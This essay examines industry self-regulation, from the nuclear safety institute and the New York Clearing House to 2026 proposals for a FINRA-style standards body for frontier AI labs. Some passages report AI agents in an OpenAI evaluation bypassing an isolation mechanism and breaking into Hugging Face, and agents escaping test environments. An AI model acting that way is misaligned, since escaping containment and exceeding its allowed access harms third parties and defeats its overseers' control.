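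The institute probably helped, since it found that the Peach Bottom plant was dangerous and pressed the owner to act. No one knows how much of the 90% fall the institute caused.

### The New York Clearing House

New York's banks developed stronger penalties more than a century earlier, with almost no government backing. Depositors could not easily judge whether a bank was sound, so when one failed because of bad loans, the news could start runs on the rest. A run can ruin even a healthy bank, because it must sell its assets quickly and cheaply to pay everyone who wants cash.

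The banks founded the New York Clearing House Association in 1853 as a central place to settle the cheques they received drawn on one another. It later took on the job of preventing panics, at first by having its members pool their cash reserves. But Yue and Ingram explain that pooling didn't reward cautious banks for contributing and let reckless banks take risks at the cautious banks' expense.

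From the 1870s the association used loan certificates instead. During a panic, a member could borrow certificates and use them to settle its debts to other members, which left it more cash for its depositors. The borrower paid interest of 6–10% to the banks that lent to it. This interest gave banks with spare reserves a reason to help and discouraged weak banks from borrowing more than they needed.

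Lending to a rival in a panic is dangerous, so the members watched each other closely. They had to hold large reserves and report their condition every week, and the association could examine a member's books at any time, for instance after hearing a rumour. New banks needed approval from a special committee and a majority of the members. The association could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden during a crisis. An expelled bank lost access to the daily settlement of cheques and to emergency credit.

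The association issued certificates eight times before 1907 without a loss. Drawing on research with Jiao Luo, Yue and Ingram report that membership reduced a bank's chance of failure by 56%. Since the association chose its members, they would probably have failed less often anyway. The researchers adjusted for this, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how well they did so.

They also found that Manhattan banks as a whole, including non-members, failed less often after the association began regulating. This comparison is less persuasive because the National Banking Act of 1863 imposed higher reserve requirements on nationally chartered banks during the same period.

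Yue and Ingram attribute the association's success to five conditions:

- The banks were already used to cooperating in the settlement of cheques.
- The interest on certificates rewarded prudent banks and discouraged others from borrowing freely.
- The association could inspect, suspend and expel its members.
- Its 50 to 60 members worked close together, so bankers knew one another and news travelled fast.
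- The government offered no solution of its own to bank panics, which left room for a private one.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that not all five conditions are necessary. By Rees's account, each utility operated in isolation before Three Mile Island, so the institute had little earlier cooperation to build on. It also worked alongside a strong regulator, whose power to close plants made the institute's warnings more effective.

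### Why the clearing house lost its role

The association protected its members, but depositors' fears also extended to institutions outside it. From the late 1890s, trust companies, which had begun by managing the money of the wealthy, competed with banks for deposits and loans. The association excluded these companies and refused to help them when panic struck in 1907, and the crisis deepened.

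The association's powers had already become controversial. In the 1890s clearing houses began issuing certificates in small denominations, which the public used as money. Populist politicians accused them of usurping the federal government's authority, and by 1907 many of the certificates were recognisably illegal. Progressive reformers also distrusted big businesses that wrote their own rules, and the panic strengthened their case. When the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, took over in 1914, the association stopped regulating banking.

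Yue and Ingram argue that the banks formed the association to fill a gap the government had left, not to fend off regulation. Decades of largely successful self-regulation did not prevent the government from taking over after one serious failure.

Antitrust limits on joint boycotts would make it hard for a modern industry to copy the association. Barnett and King add that antitrust law often forbids a central industry body from controlling or punishing its members. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned that oil executives would want assurances that joint safety work would not be used as evidence against them in an antitrust case. The nuclear industry reduces this problem by leaving the heaviest penalties to its insurer and regulator.

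### Is self-regulation only a smokescreen?

Critics argue that industries adopt codes to look responsible while changing little, and many codes fit that description. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a review by Darnall and Carmin of 61 voluntary environmental programmes, mostly American, run by governments, industries and third parties. Two thirds of the programmes did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirements.

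The nuclear institute and the clearing house differed from these programmes in two important ways. Experts from outside the firm checked its operations, and a firm that did badly could lose something it needed, such as affordable insurance or emergency credit. Responsible Care had neither feature in its first decade.

Those enforcing the rules also stood to lose money if they were too lenient. A New York bank that overlooked a rival's bad loans might have to lend to it in the next panic. The nuclear insurer has to pay when a badly run plant is damaged. It has less direct reason to care about the plant's neighbours, especially as federal law limits what operators owe them, but many failures that would endanger neighbours would also wreck the plant.

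Keeping the rule-writers separate from the lobbyists also helps. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that the American Petroleum Institute's role as the oil industry's main lobbyist had compromised its safety standards. One industry representative said the institute's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a standard nearly every company could already meet. The commission therefore recommended that any safety institute for offshore drilling be independent of the lobby.

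The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised the nuclear institute for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The institute keeps its grades confidential, which may encourage plant managers to speak frankly but makes these criticisms hard to settle, because the public can judge the institute only by results. Unplanned shutdowns were once common enough for outsiders to notice whether plants were improving, but meltdowns are so rare that a long run without one is little evidence that the inspectors are still strict enough.

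## Frontier AI labs and the risk of a disaster at any one of them

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have most of the features that create a reputation commons. Researchers move between them. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs also build similar systems by similar methods, so a dangerous flaw in one lab's model is some evidence about the others.

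Outsiders also struggle to tell which labs are careful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that outside testers see a model only if the company agrees, and that there is no settled science for assessing what they find. A law that paused or banned advanced AI would bind every lab, whatever its safety record. On this reasoning, each lab has a stake in its rivals' safety.

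### Do people judge all AI by one system?

Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis tested part of this reasoning in *The AI Double Standard* (2024). In their first experiment, 720 people judged an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, and then all assistants of that kind. When the assistant had acted immorally, people thought worse of the whole group, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and described it only as an AI or a human. People still thought worse of AIs in general after one AI acted immorally, but they no longer did the same for humans.

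A name is a rough stand-in for a brand, so the second result suggests that a careful lab cannot fully protect itself by making its model distinctive. But the participants judged AI systems, not the companies behind them, and they might still distinguish between Google and OpenAI when choosing a product.

No published study appears to have measured how an incident at one frontier lab affected its rivals' value or the public's trust in them. The share-price method that Barnett and King used for chemical firms would be hard to apply because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and Google and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI models. A new Chinese model also set off a fall in AI-related shares that month, which would obscure the effect of a break-in by OpenAI's agents,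 the most obvious incident to study.

The closest thing to evidence of spillover is a judgement by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments and bypassed safeguards, had damaged trust in AI. The committee was referring to AI as a whole, not to particular labs.

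### What the labs already share

The labs' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The forum also publishes guidance on testing and managing risks.

The forum does not grade its members as the nuclear institute does, and it does not penalize labs that ignore its guidance. Sharing information can work without penalties when every member gains, as when one lab warns the others of an attack they may face next. A lab has much less incentive to report news that would embarrass it, or to act on news when doing so would delay a profitable model.

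Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a lab to accept such delays alone. The company had promised to pause developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

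This is the problem of the lone firm that pays for a safety programme while its rivals share the benefit. The argument also suits a company that would rather not pause, so one can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have stopped if its rivals had agreed to. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. But a lab that endorses a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others agree to one.

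### A FINRA for AI

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to agree, provided that they and civil society took part and the standards were binding.

The labs had another reason to want common rules. That same month, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI also made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. According to Claims Journal, both companies called the demands excessive, and industry leaders complained that officials were deciding case by case.

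Hassabis published a detailed plan on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. FINRA's members are American brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), labs would fund the new body, but its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous capabilities. At first, labs would volunteer their models for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*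 (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

People who seldom agree supported the plan. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control.

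Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Others doubted that FINRA was a good model. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply with its rules. FINRA labelled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 qualified.

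The Council on Foreign Relations compares labs that pay for their own evaluation with the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The council recommends going further by not letting AI companies fund the writing of standards, while still letting them fund shared testing equipment.

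Pre-emption explains only part of Hassabis's plan, because a company trying to avoid regulation would not normally ask the government to supervise it and eventually compel it to comply. But the plan would give the labs influence over the rules, and a working system of tests might satisfy politicians who would otherwise demand stricter regulation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Hassabis had already proposed a standards body in June, before this incident.

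Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July, partly in response to the break-in. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* cites the break-in and says the alliance's purpose is to build and share open tools to protect software and AI agents. It lists more than 100 inaugural partners, including Amazon, IBM, SpaceXAI and Hugging Face itself.

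When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in, closed AI tools blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia argued that the incident showed defenders everywhere needed such models, and it warned governments against blanket restrictions on them.

The alliance therefore also served a commercial and political cause its leading members were already promoting. By 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed a letter defending open-weight AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter, and they were also outside the alliance, according to Cawley (2026) in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*.

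The alliance is a project for sharing tools. Its announcement mentions no code of conduct, inspections or penalties, so the alliance is not yet a form of industry self-regulation. Its members also used an accident at a closed lab to argue for open models, rather than acting as if they shared a reputation with OpenAI.

The consumer group Public Citizen drew the opposite lesson in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, arguing that the break-in had discredited voluntary initiatives. It asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent audits and regulators able to remove dangerous systems. These rules would have applied to every lab, including those not involved in the break-in.

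### Where the plan stands in December 2026

The Trump administration considered creating a body like the one Hassabis had described and placing it under the Securities and Exchange Commission. It drafted an executive order, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The three companies had begun talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

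By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch their safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* gives the group's name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

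Without a supervising agency, this body would lack an important part of FINRA's authority. American brokers generally must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, but a lab could refuse to join a private authority or leave it after an unwelcome finding.

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, appoint an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* links the meeting to concern over incidents such as the break-in.

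The accord also says company representatives will meet regularly to set standards. In October the administration created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who had overseen FINRA when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that Clayton will give the labs an "implicit green light" for a self-regulatory organisation and consider whether the government needs new powers to oversee it.

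According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told labs to report incidents and started work in mid-October 2026 on a 120-day timeline. That period ends in early 2027. The labs' own authority had apparently not launched by early December 2026.

### Do outsiders punish the labs together?

Several of the penalties in 2026 fell on individual labs. The June export controls applied to Anthropic's models. In November, California sued OpenAI, but not its competitors, over the break-in, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. Two days later, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

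These cases show that outsiders can tell labs apart well enough to penalize one of them. This limits the reputation commons but does not rule it out. It was well known in 1984 that Union Carbide owned the plant at Bhopal, yet insurers became wary of other chemical companies. A court needs to know who caused an accident, but outsiders deciding whether to trust the other labs also need evidence that those labs would have prevented it.

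Activists do not always single out the worst firm. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), David Baron and Daniel Diermeier model a campaign as a demand backed by a threat of harm and a promised reward. Activists choose their target partly by how they expect it to respond, so they may prefer a firm that has more to lose or is more willing to concede.

Anthropic fits this description of a soft target, because it presents itself as especially concerned with safety. But the statement's organisers criticised it on specific grounds, saying that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and citing its decision to drop its commitment to pause. The soft-target argument may help explain why they chose Anthropic, but it doesn't rebut their criticisms. The argument also doesn't fit the California case well, because the state sued the company whose agents had carried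 out the attack.

Proposed bans are a clearer example of a collective sanction. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, but a serious accident at any lab could win it more votes.

### Why a lab might not protect its rivals

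A lab may gain from a competitor's accident if customers switch to its own model, but it may lose overall if the accident is likely enough to lead to rules that bind every lab. Suppose a lab would win $2bn of business after a rival's accident but would lose $30bn if the government then paused the whole industry. The accident would leave the lab worse off on average if the chance of a pause were above about 7%. Labs that think a pause is unlikely have much less reason to help their rivals.

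Labs outside an agreement can also free ride, and an accident at one of them could still damage the members, as the failure of New York's trust companies damaged the city's banks in 1907. Compulsory testing for models distributed in the United States would apply to foreign companies that want American customers. But, as Kahn notes, it would not cover a model that another country built for its own military. It would also be hard to enforce against open-weight models that people can download from abroad.

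If the labs respond by putting companies that stay outside at a disadvantage, they may run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Labs can share warnings about cyberattacks with little legal risk, because this does not reduce competition. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, since it restricts what customers can buy.

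Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett discuss this difficulty in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other labs would then pause similar work until they had made it safe. Alaga and Schuett consider several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement, and warn that antitrust law could obstruct some of them.

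Government supervision could help protect self-regulation from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law by ordering its members to cut a non-member broker's telephone connections without a hearing. The federal regulator had no power to review that decision. But in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because the regulator supervised those rates. These cases rest on securities law, so they would not automatically protect AI companies even if a federal agency supervised them. A private authority with only implicit government approval would have an even weaker defence.

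A more basic objection is that the worst AI accidents could cause far more damage than any company is worth. A lab worth $200bn can lose at most $200bn, whether its model causes $600bn of damage or $6tn. Concern for reputation therefore gives labs too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. It may still encourage precautions that prevent both small and large accidents, but labs could also respond to small accidents by reassuring the public instead of improving safety.

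### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, a 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, would replace part of this uncertain reputational link with a legal one. If a lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest, with riskier labs paying more. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. Each must contribute if an accident at any reactor causes more damage than its owner's insurance covers.

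Suppose there are five equally risky labs, each worth $200bn, and one causes $600bn of damage. It pays $200bn and goes bankrupt, and the other four pay $100bn each. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $3bn a year would cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. The measure would save the lab only $2bn a year on average, so the lab would not adopt it on its own initiative. But it would also save each rival $1bn a year, for a total saving of $6bn. The rivals would have good reason to press the lab to adopt the measure, or to help pay for it.

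Labs could not use publicity as a cheaper substitute for safety under this rule, because reassuring the public does not reduce the damage that rivals must pay for. The rule would also apply to labs that refused to join a voluntary body, if they had assets in the court's jurisdiction.

The rivals would still need a way to inspect one another and act on what they found, which raises the antitrust problem again. Each might also leave the monitoring to the other three. Setting higher shares for riskier labs would require a reliable measure of risk, which outsiders do not yet have. And if the damage exceeded the $1tn that all five labs were worth together, nobody would pay the remainder, so the labs would have no financial reason to consider it when deciding how much to spend on safety.
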